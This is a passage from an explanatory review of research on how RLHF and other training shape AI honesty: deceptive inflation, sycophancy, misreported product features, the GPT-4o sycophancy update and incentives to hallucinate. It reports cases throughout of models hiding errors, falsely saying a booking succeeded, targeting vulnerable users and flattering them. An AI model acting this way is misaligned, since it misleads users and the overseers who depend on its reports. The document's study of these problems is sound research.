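The −2 is the average of 1 and −5. An agent that reports errors earns 3.5 on average (half of 11 plus half of −4) and appears to earn the same. An agent that hides them earns 3.0 but appears to earn 4.5, so training favours hiding. When Lang and colleagues ran a small simulation with these values, the agent learned to hide its errors.

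The rater in this example is already quite suspicious, but honest reporting would score higher only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaved would put it that high, because an agent that always attempts the installation leaves a silent log only when it has failed. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true reward agree on average if the rater knows the agent's behaviour and reasons perfectly. But training keeps changing that behaviour, so the rater would have to keep relearning it.

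### A rater who suspects too much

A more suspicious rater doesn't always help. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the agent does best to stop after the drivers, for a reward of 1. If the rater is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure, they value stopping at −4.4. Attempting the installation openly is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly because they can see that the agent isn't hiding anything. Training therefore favours the attempt, even though it will probably fail.

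Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the hidden error deceptive inflation. Both definitions compare the trained agent with the best possible one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the rater overestimates the agent's work by more, and the work looks better than the best agent's.
- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates the agent's work by less, but the work is truly worse than the best agent's.

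Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, gives a household example in an interview by Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who has to clean the house but would rather play can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. Or he can carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him working, which is overjustification. This route takes longer and disturbs his parents while they watch television.

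By the main theorem, if training picks an agent that isn't the best, and the best one doesn't also look best to the rater, the chosen agent must show at least one of these two failures. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that comparisons are unlimited, and that optimization is perfect. It doesn't predict how large the failures will be. The agent need not intend to deceive, because, as Emmons says, the definition deliberately leaves out what goes on inside the agent.

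A developer who knew the rater's beliefs exactly could try to infer the true rewards from the ratings. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, this method produced the best behaviour in three out of four cases, one of them by luck. It failed on the hidden error above because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors. The developer therefore cannot learn from any number of ratings which setting the rater would prefer when the installation succeeds.

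### The shop assistant

The experiments in *Machine Bullshit* put a language model in a similar position. The assistant has a list of features for three products, while the customer can see only the prices. In one example, the customer wants the cheapest microwave with a quick-start button. Two of the microwaves have the button, but the list doesn't specify whether the cheapest of the three does. Before RLHF, the assistant said that this was unclear. Afterwards, it said that all three had the button and recommended the cheapest.

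The researchers created 3,600 scenarios like this, varying only what the assistant's list said about the cheapest product. Another AI model then read each answer and recorded whether the assistant had said the product had the feature. For Llama-3-8b, a model with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| What the assistant's list said | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
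|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A smaller model, Llama-2-7b, changed in much the same way. This change makes the assistant's claims much less reliable for the customer. If half of the products have the feature, a claim that a product has it would be right 88% of the time before training and 59% after.

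The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to the truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it, while a bullshitter doesn't care either way. To measure this in a model, the researchers compare what it says with what it seems to believe. They ask it separately, as a yes-or-no question, whether the product has the feature, and treat the probability it gives to "yes" as its belief. The Bullshit Index is then

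index = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between belief and claim, μ₁ is the average belief for products the model says have the feature, μ₀ is the average for the others, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of products the model says have the feature.

Suppose a model believes that four products have a feature with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If it says that only the first two have the feature, r is 0.95 and the index is 0.05. If it says that only the first and last do, its average belief is 0.5 both for those two products and for the other two, so r is 0 and the index is 1. If it says that only the last two do, it is systematically lying, and r is −0.95. The index is again 0.05, which is consistent with Frankfurt's distinction between lying and indifference to the truth.

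### Indifference or a lower bar?

The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Training had made the model much more likely to claim that a product had a feature even when its measured belief in that claim was low. The researchers conclude that training mainly weakened the link between the model's claims and its beliefs, rather than making those beliefs less accurate. This is plausible because the model only had to repeat facts given in its instructions.

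The measure of belief is rough, though. The yes-or-no question had no "not specified" option, so the model had to guess about unspecified features. The researchers also acknowledge that these probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty.

Another weakness of the index is that it can rise even when the model is not indifferent to the truth. If the model with four products claims the feature for the first three, its index is 0.27, yet its claims still follow its beliefs perfectly. In signal detection terms, it has only lowered its criterion for saying yes, with no change in sensitivity.

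The table of claims lets us separate sensitivity to the truth from readiness to say yes. The assistant's d′, which measures how well its claims distinguished products that had the feature from products that lacked it, fell from about 2.3 to 1.5, and its criterion for saying yes became much looser. The assistant became less sensitive to the truth and much too ready to say yes, but it was not completely indifferent to the truth, because its d′ would then have been zero.

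Training also changed the style of the answers. The researchers had an AI judge look for four kinds of misleading language, including paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shop. The four kinds rose by only about 4% to 10% on two other sets of questions, one about political topics and one covering a hundred kinds of AI assistant. People who labelled a sample of answers agreed with each other only slightly better than chance, so the exact figures for style are less reliable than those for product features.

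### Who did the rating?

The ratings used in this training came from Llama-3.1-70B, a larger AI model playing the "customer", rather than from humans. The trained models came from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project by some of the same researchers. The "customer" read conversations with two shops' assistants and chose the service it found more satisfactory, without seeing the hidden features. If a customer in that position believes both assistants, it will prefer the one that says the cheap microwave has the button.

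Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against people. They asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios, and the majority chose the same shop as the AI every time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios are very few. If the true rate of agreement were 75%, all ten would still match about 6% of the time.

They also tested trained assistants on real people. One hundred participants shopped with an assistant trained on the simulated customer's immediate ratings. They rated its service 3.74 out of 5 on average, but the rating fell to 2.65 once the buyers had learned whether their purchase met the requirement. In the end 64% regretted their decision. So people did approve of bad advice when they couldn't see the facts. However, nobody in the study used the assistant as it was before training, so it can't show how much of the damage training did. (A second assistant, whose simulated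 rater had learned the outcome before rating, did much better.)

*Machine Bullshit* also reports that paltering (misleading people with true statements) harmed customers' decisions more after RLHF. It describes the customers as humans, but its human studies are about labelling misleading language, so these customers were probably simulated too.

The setting also made this result more likely. The assistant works for a shop, its reward is the customer's satisfaction at the end of a conversation, and nothing else in the training rewards honesty. Commercial models get many other kinds of training, and real shops have to deal with returns and bad reviews. The models in the experiment were also small. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding customer satisfaction can teach a model to misreport facts it has access to, but much weaker evidence about how often today's chatbots do this.

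### Users and paid raters

The simulated customer rated an assistant it was using, whereas a paid annotator usually rates answers to somebody else's question. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also used simulated users, to study what happens when developers train LLMs on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up.

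In one setting, a user asks for a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error, and after training, the model often said the booking had gone through. The researchers then used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

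In a setting where users asked for personal advice, the researchers made only some users willing to reward harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving normally with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity hardly changed.

Training on paid annotators' ratings would make this kind of targeting difficult, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. Williams and colleagues point out that it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Annotators who hold the conversation themselves are an exception, because they may reveal something about who they are. Users also have a stake in the answer. Someone who needs a flight wants to hear that it is booked, while an annotator isn't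 taking the trip and can follow instructions to penalize unsupported claims. Developers are still interested in users' reactions, partly because they cost nothing to collect.

Chandna and colleagues rely on this difference in their critique of the reading-comprehension experiment by Wen and colleagues. They accept that commercial systems have learned to mislead people, but they attribute this to training on user feedback, which they call "importantly different" from annotators' ratings. One of them, Micah Carroll, also co-led the 2024 study with Williams. Carroll and Williams cited the experiment as support, reasoning that if a model could fool annotators, it could fool users more easily. The critique has since weakened that support, so their study now depends more on its simulated users.

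The distinction between the two groups isn't sharp. The "general" reward in the reading experiment was based on votes from Chatbot Arena, whose visitors are unpaid and write their own questions, but are also there to compare models.

Hidden information is a problem for both annotators and users, because an annotator who can't see that the booking failed has no more reason than a user to doubt the confirmation. But a developer can give annotators the record of what the model did and pay them to read it. This would solve the problem in the flight booking and microwave examples. It would help less with an agent that has worked for hours and left thousands of lines of logs, most of which the annotator would have to skip.

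## What does sycophancy reveal about what raters reward?

Suppose the user who asks which planet is closest to Earth adds, "I think it's Venus." An answer that repeats this belief will easily seem plausible to that user. If the user also rates the answer, Venus has an advantage that it wouldn't have with a rater who had no opinion. Sycophancy is therefore a good way to study how people's beliefs affect training. It is also easy to test, because researchers can add a belief to a question and see whether the answer changes.

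Sycophancy covers several behaviours. A model may agree with a false claim, or answer correctly and then give way when the user objects. Both produce false statements. A model may also flatter the user, for example by praising a weak poem or saying they were right to walk out of their sister's wedding. There may be no fact about who was right at the wedding, so evidence about flattery bears on truth only indirectly.

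### Sharma's study of 2023

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found all of these behaviours in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 changed its answer on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user said they liked it.

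Developers had trained all five on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the preference data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the part of HH-RLHF that deals with helpfulness, and had GPT-4 record how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as being more truthful or better written. They then fitted

P(A is preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … ))

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that raters seem to give that feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that weren't used to fit it, about as many as a preference model (also called a reward model) with 52 billion parameters.

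Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. Even the strongest features changed that probability by only about six percentage points, but optimization can greatly amplify a small preference. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 56% of otherwise equal comparisons, training at β = 10 multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by about 11.

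However, the measure of agreement was broad. It combined agreement with what users stated and with what they implied, which may make it look stronger when compared with single features. It covered both users' preferences and their beliefs, so an answer could score well on it by matching a user's taste or agreeing with a true belief.

A second experiment used 266 misconceptions. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment, and the researchers scored possible replies with the preference model from Claude 2's training. A well-written reply that agreed with the user scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions, the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended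 to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The design favored the agreeing replies, because the researchers chose each of them from 4,096 attempts to see how people would respond to a very capable sycophantic model. A bare correction is also a dull answer, so part of the 95% may reflect a preference for explanation. And the crowdworkers weren't the users who held the misconceptions. Their choices show that a polished falsehood can persuade a stranger, which matters for whether training rewards plausibility, but they don't show that people reward agreement with themselves.

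Optimizing for this preference model sometimes reduced sycophancy. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers agreed less with users' wrong suggestions and less often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 began to repeat such mistakes more often and give more biased feedback. It was already somewhat sycophantic when that stage began.

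The preference model also seems to have been better able to identify truthful answers than its usual scores reflected. When the researchers began the conversation it was scoring with a request for truthful answers, it selected less sycophantic ones. They also tested it on 4,096 replies from a model they had told to agree with users. On the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge could have found a truthful reply about three quarters of the time, but the preference model picked one only about a quarter of the time.

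### Agreement that users deserve

Raters should often prefer the answer that agrees with the user, because the user is often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement in three preference datasets. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

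| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claim | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

On factual questions, raters in all three datasets rewarded agreement with the user more when the user's claim was valid than when experts or the evidence were divided. We would expect this if they were responding partly to the truth. On moral questions, Chatbot Arena's voters rewarded agreement most when the user was in the wrong. In every dataset, the most common result was that the two answers agreed with the user equally.

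These figures weaken the claim that people simply like being agreed with. A reward model trained on many valid claims could still learn a general rule that agreement is good and apply it to invalid ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they didn't train a model on the data to test it.

### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model praised users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

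OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT-4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and the model's memory of past conversations may have increased sycophancy in some cases. Earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

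The update did well on OpenAI's standard pre-release tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the update.

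The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-up votes should do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good. The expert testers noticed more because they were instead judging whether the model behaved as it should.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, could now block a release even when A/B results were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to consider a trial phase for volunteers.

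The OpenAI case is the best-known example of human feedback making a commercial model more sycophantic, but it is weak evidence about how much the feedback contributed. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and hasn't published an experiment that removes only the thumbs-up reward. The case also concerns users' reactions rather than annotators' comparisons. If OpenAI is right, the main reward it already used had been restraining sycophancy.

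### Advice about other people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared personal advice from 11 AI models with advice from people. It reports that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was "48% higher". The models' rate was therefore about 58% if the increase is relative, or about 87% if it is in percentage points.

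It almost certainly means percentage points. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the 39% baseline. The headline figure also matches the average of the results on three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47). The 51 can't be a relative increase because it comes from a comparison with a human rate of zero, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

That human rate was zero because the researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and kept only those where the community had said yes. The models could therefore err only by being too lenient, and one that answered at random would have sided with the poster half of the time. On the general requests, the researchers counted only answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action, which for a typical model was 885 out of 3,027. Even so, a gap of 48 points is hard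 to dismiss.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the supportive chatbot were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it slightly more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

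The comparison exaggerates the appeal of sycophancy, because neither chatbot was told to be fair. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they told one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They had also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so the critical chatbot may have been wrong as often as the supportive one. People preferred support to blanket condemnation, but the researchers didn't test how they would rate an honest adviser who agreed with them on some points. They acknowledge that they had no neutral version, partly because participants often took neutral replies as support.

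Still, participants didn't seem to notice the one-sidedness. In the live conversations, about 7% of those who had the supportive chatbot spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who had the critical one. A rater who mistakes agreement for a fair assessment will reward agreement even when trying to reward fairness.

### Rating answers to your own questions

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts, and there are two reasons to expect this. Someone who writes "I think it's Venus" believes it, while a stranger rating the answer may not. The writer also has something to lose, since being corrected, even by a chatbot, means having been wrong in front of someone.

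The existing evidence is mixed. Chatbot Arena's voters ask their own questions, and their preference for agreement grew from 7.8 points when little depended on the user's claim to 16.3 when a lot did. Among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, whom Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe as playing the role of a user, the preference fell from 12.5 points to 2.9 as more depended on the claim. This fits the conjecture, because only real users care how their disputes turn out. But the crowdworkers' overall preference for agreement was slightly stronger than the voters', and the two datasets contain different questions and models.

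The experiments by Cheng and colleagues point the other way, if anything. Participants who only imagined being in a dispute rated the supportive reply 0.6 to 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale, compared with about 0.5 points for those discussing their own conflict. The imagined disputes were more clear-cut and the format was different, so this isn't a fair test either. But it suggests that annotators asked to put themselves in the user's place could take on some of the user's bias.

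A fairly cheap experiment could directly test whether people prefer answers that agree with them because they asked the question or because they hold the belief. Researchers could collect questions from people who hold a false belief and write two answers to each, one that agrees and one that corrects. Three groups would then choose between the answers: the people who asked, strangers who share the belief, and strangers who don't. If the askers chose agreement more often than strangers with the same belief, having asked the question would explain the difference. If strangers who held the belief chose agreement more often than strangers who didn't, the belief would explain the difference.

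Even a modest difference between askers and strangers could change the effect of training. If 60% of askers and 45% of strangers preferred the agreeing answer, a reward model trained on the askers' ratings would score that answer 0.41 higher than the alternative, while one trained on the strangers' ratings would score it 0.20 lower. Training would then make agreement more common in the first case and less common in the second. About 170 independent ratings from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If raters turned out to prefer agreement because they hold the belief, rather than because they asked the question, hiring independent annotators would help only with beliefs that the annotators don't share.

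### Sycophancy without raters

Models can also become sycophantic without anyone comparing answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models to sound warmer, without using preference comparisons. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals, and accuracy fell most when users expressed vulnerability. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) add, in a summary for the University of Oxford, that the warm models were 40% more likely to validate false beliefs.

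Perhaps models learn from ordinary writing that warm people seldom contradict each other, so training a model to be warm also makes it more likely to agree with users. In that case, if raters prefer warm answers, training on their ratings could make a model more sycophantic even if no rater ever preferred a false statement to a true one.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Its three tests measured how much the models gave way when challenged, agreed with users' opinions and flattered people who asked for advice. After supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

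The test of giving way matters most for truth, because it counts how often a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. Preference training made this less common in two of the three models:

| Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |

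One of the largest later increases came during training with verifiable rewards. OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after this further stage. An automatic check gives no credit for agreeing with someone's politics, so it isn't clear why agreement rose.

These results are strong evidence that preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy, but weaker evidence that sycophancy has sources other than human ratings. Other AI models, already trained on preferences, wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so the three open models may have learned sycophancy by imitating them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The preference stage wasn't a very direct test of human ratings either. For instance, an AI model judged most of Tülu 3's preference pairs. The researchers also found that, in all three models, a pattern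 of internal activity associated with sycophancy was stronger for the chosen answers in the preference data than for the rejected ones.

The instructions given to AI judges can introduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write scoring rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the rubric for social harmony, the judge had to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on 20 such rubrics, one at a time. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers on average, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics favoured the opposite values. The effect is small, even though the researchers had picked the values most likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

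Information about the user can have a larger effect, without further training. In the same study, putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile had little effect, so the models were apparently adapting to the user and not just reacting to extra text.

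### How sycophantic are recent models?

The same tests are among the most recent to compare models from different companies. Each of the 3,298 prompts contains a doubtful claim and pressure to accept it, such as flattery or an appeal to authority. Without a profile, the 14 models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. The average was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, which all have newer successors.

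The researchers invented the users and wrote the prompts to provoke agreement, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models flatter people in ordinary use. The differences between models are more informative. One model almost never gave in on this test while another did so nearly half of the time, and companies don't publish enough about their training to show why. But if human ratings do push models towards agreement, some developers have found ways to counteract nearly all of that push, at least on prompts like these.

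## What evidence suggests that human ratings are not the main problem?

Sharma and colleagues found that raters preferred answers that agreed with the user but also, other things being equal, preferred truthful answers. People who doubt that ratings are the main problem can cite that preference for truth. They can also point out that models made things up before anyone rated their answers, and still do when the reward comes from an automatic check instead of human ratings.

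### Does truth count for nothing?

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that training on human ratings rewards what seems plausible rather than what is true. It says ratings reflect qualities such as fluency and tone, which leaves "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". The gradient is the direction in which training adjusts a model, so the claim is that an answer never scores higher for being true. In the paper's first example, a model with no access to shipping records tells a customer that a package should arrive within three to five business days.

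Taken literally, the claim that training on human ratings rewards plausibility rather than truth is false. In Hosking and colleagues' study, factual errors lowered scores, though less than refusals did. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' datasets, raters rewarded agreement with the user more when the user's factual claim was valid than when it was contested. When Chandna and colleagues gave both the model and the reward model the full text of the story, accuracy rose along with the learned reward.

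Even a weak preference for truth among raters can help, because optimization amplifies it just as it amplifies a bias. But this preference helps only if raters notice errors often enough to outweigh the appeal of wrong answers that sound better.

DeVilling's paper is conceptual and has no data of its own. DeVilling claims that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over an accurate one that hedges, but cites Stiennon and colleagues, who compared summaries of Reddit posts and didn't test hedging. DeVilling also calls indifference to truth "structural" in RLHF, which is hard to reconcile with the proposed remedy, that developers train raters to penalize assertions the model has no grounds for. If raters can do that, RLHF can reward a model for admitting that it can't see the shipping records, and the problem is what raters know and what developers ask of them.

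### What preference training did to truthfulness

The usual counterexample is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF and announced in January 2022. One of its tests was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception. Another counted how often the model invented material in tasks where everything should have come from the text supplied, such as summaries. OpenAI's announcement gave these figures, which combine several sizes of model:

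| Test | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | 22% | 21% | 41% |
| Invented material | 41% | 8% | 17% |

The finished model beat GPT-3 on both tests, but RLHF improved only one of the two results. The middle column shows that RLHF doubled the score on the misconceptions test and also doubled the rate of invented material. The whole reduction in invented material came from imitating good examples, and RLHF reversed part of that reduction.

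GPT-4's results were similarly mixed. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report, the model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before RLHF and much better afterwards, but its calibration got worse. On multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap between the probability it gave an answer and how often such answers were right grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. That stage of training included more than human ratings, so the ratings may not be the only cause. DeVilling also fairly points out that such figures describe probabilities the user never sees. A model might be 60% sure that Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical steam engine in 1712 and still state it as fact.

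A gain on TruthfulQA won't necessarily carry over to other questions. The benchmark tests well-known misconceptions that plenty of text corrects, so a model's training data usually includes both the right answer and the wrong one. Raters may also know the right answer or can quickly look it up. Training on their ratings then only has to shift the model from one familiar answer to the other. It might even teach the model to answer cautiously whenever a question seems to involve a myth, which would raise the score without adding knowledge.

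In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, which few people have written about, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in the autumn. A rater comparing 3 July with 15 June has no reason to prefer either, so DeVilling is right that truth carries no gradient in this case. Ratings can't teach the model the date, but they can affect whether it gives one.

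Newer results on preference training are mixed. For example, *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* contains evidence for both sides.

The 2026 paper measured how often a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the true answer to a TruthfulQA question a higher probability than the false ones. The starting model did so on 50.0% of questions. Ordinary direct preference optimization lowered the figure to 47.2%, while a version that also used labels for factual errors raised it to 58.5%. The paper concludes that preference training without factual supervision harms factuality. But in the same results, ordinary preference training improved a model that had first been fine-tuned on factually correct examples, raising its score from 39.3% to 45.2%.

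*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran five published methods for making models more accurate. Neither the three that used reinforcement learning nor the two that learned from preference data did reliably better than the base model on a common benchmark. On short questions, training after supervised fine-tuning never changed accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points. One method corrected 38 TruthfulQA answers but made 42 correct ones wrong. Because these methods were designed to improve factuality, the results are little evidence about ordinary ratings, but they suggest that replacing the preferences with another reward isn't enough to make a model truthful.

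### Errors that begin before any rating

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, explain confident errors without mentioning raters' tastes at all. Their first argument concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Imagine a quiz in which half of the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can take it, if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. They prove that

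error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − V/E − δ

V is the number of acceptable responses to a question, E is the number of wrong ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the cut-off. For a question about someone's birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is tiny. A well-calibrated model that misjudged 10% of the quiz would get at least 19% of birthdays wrong when writing answers.

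Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn, and the paper estimates how often a model will get them wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. The estimate assumes good calibration, which pretraining tends to produce. A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" whenever it was unsure, so the estimate doesn't explain why later training doesn't teach models to do that.

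Their second argument is that most tests give no credit for "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave none and the tenth gave partial credit. Suppose a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing is worth 0.3 points on average and admitting ignorance is worth 0. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The guess is then worth

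0.3 − 0.7 × t/(1 − t)

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for the 30% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | +0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 |

Guessing pays only when the chance of being right exceeds t. (The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Penalizing wrong answers can change which model ranks first. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If one guesses on those 40 and the other declines to answer them, the first gets 72 right and 28 wrong on average, while the second gets 60 right and none wrong. The guesser leads 72 to 60 on an ordinary leaderboard, which counts only correct answers, but would trail 44 to 60 if each wrong answer lost a point.

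This explains why developers might produce models that guess, but not how much of the guessing comes from tests. A test doesn't train a model by itself, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short account of the same argument, acknowledges that evaluations aren't a direct cause. Tests matter because developers compare models by their scores, and because many verifiable rewards use the same all-or-nothing marking. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), lists RLHF among the effective remedies.

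The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, though. A rater who can't check a birthday is grading without an answer key. The test gives a guess with a 30% chance of being right full marks 30% of the time, but this rater gives it the same mark whether it is right or wrong. If the rater also dislikes "I don't know", the ratings encourage guessing even more than the test does.

### Models trained on automatic checks

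Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show in *Honesty Is a Race* that training on verifiable rewards can also produce confident errors, so human ratings can't be the only cause. They trained small models to say whether a Python function was correct. A model that answered "buggy" earned r points only if it also supplied an input on which the function failed. A model that answered "correct" always earned b points, because passing tests can't prove that a program is right. A model could therefore earn b points by calling a buggy program correct.

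If a model's counterexamples work a share p of the time, honesty earns p × r on average, so the simplest prediction is that honesty survives when

p × r / b > 1

One of the models started with a p of 0.735, so the reward for an honest verdict had to be about 1.36 times the reward for the bluff. Across two code models, a set of logic puzzles and a test of declining to answer maths problems, no run above the threshold ended with honesty collapsing, though runs well below it did. In one version of the logic puzzles, a simple classifier could still recover the truth from the model's internal activity after the model had stopped stating it. When the reward for "buggy" was too high, at three times the threshold, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

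No person rated any of these answers, so Bottman and Oblomkov's result counts against blaming human psychology. But they deliberately rewarded a verdict that nobody had checked, as a stand-in for bugs that real tests miss, and a rater who can't check an answer does much the same. The result therefore supports the more general worry about rewarding unverified claims.

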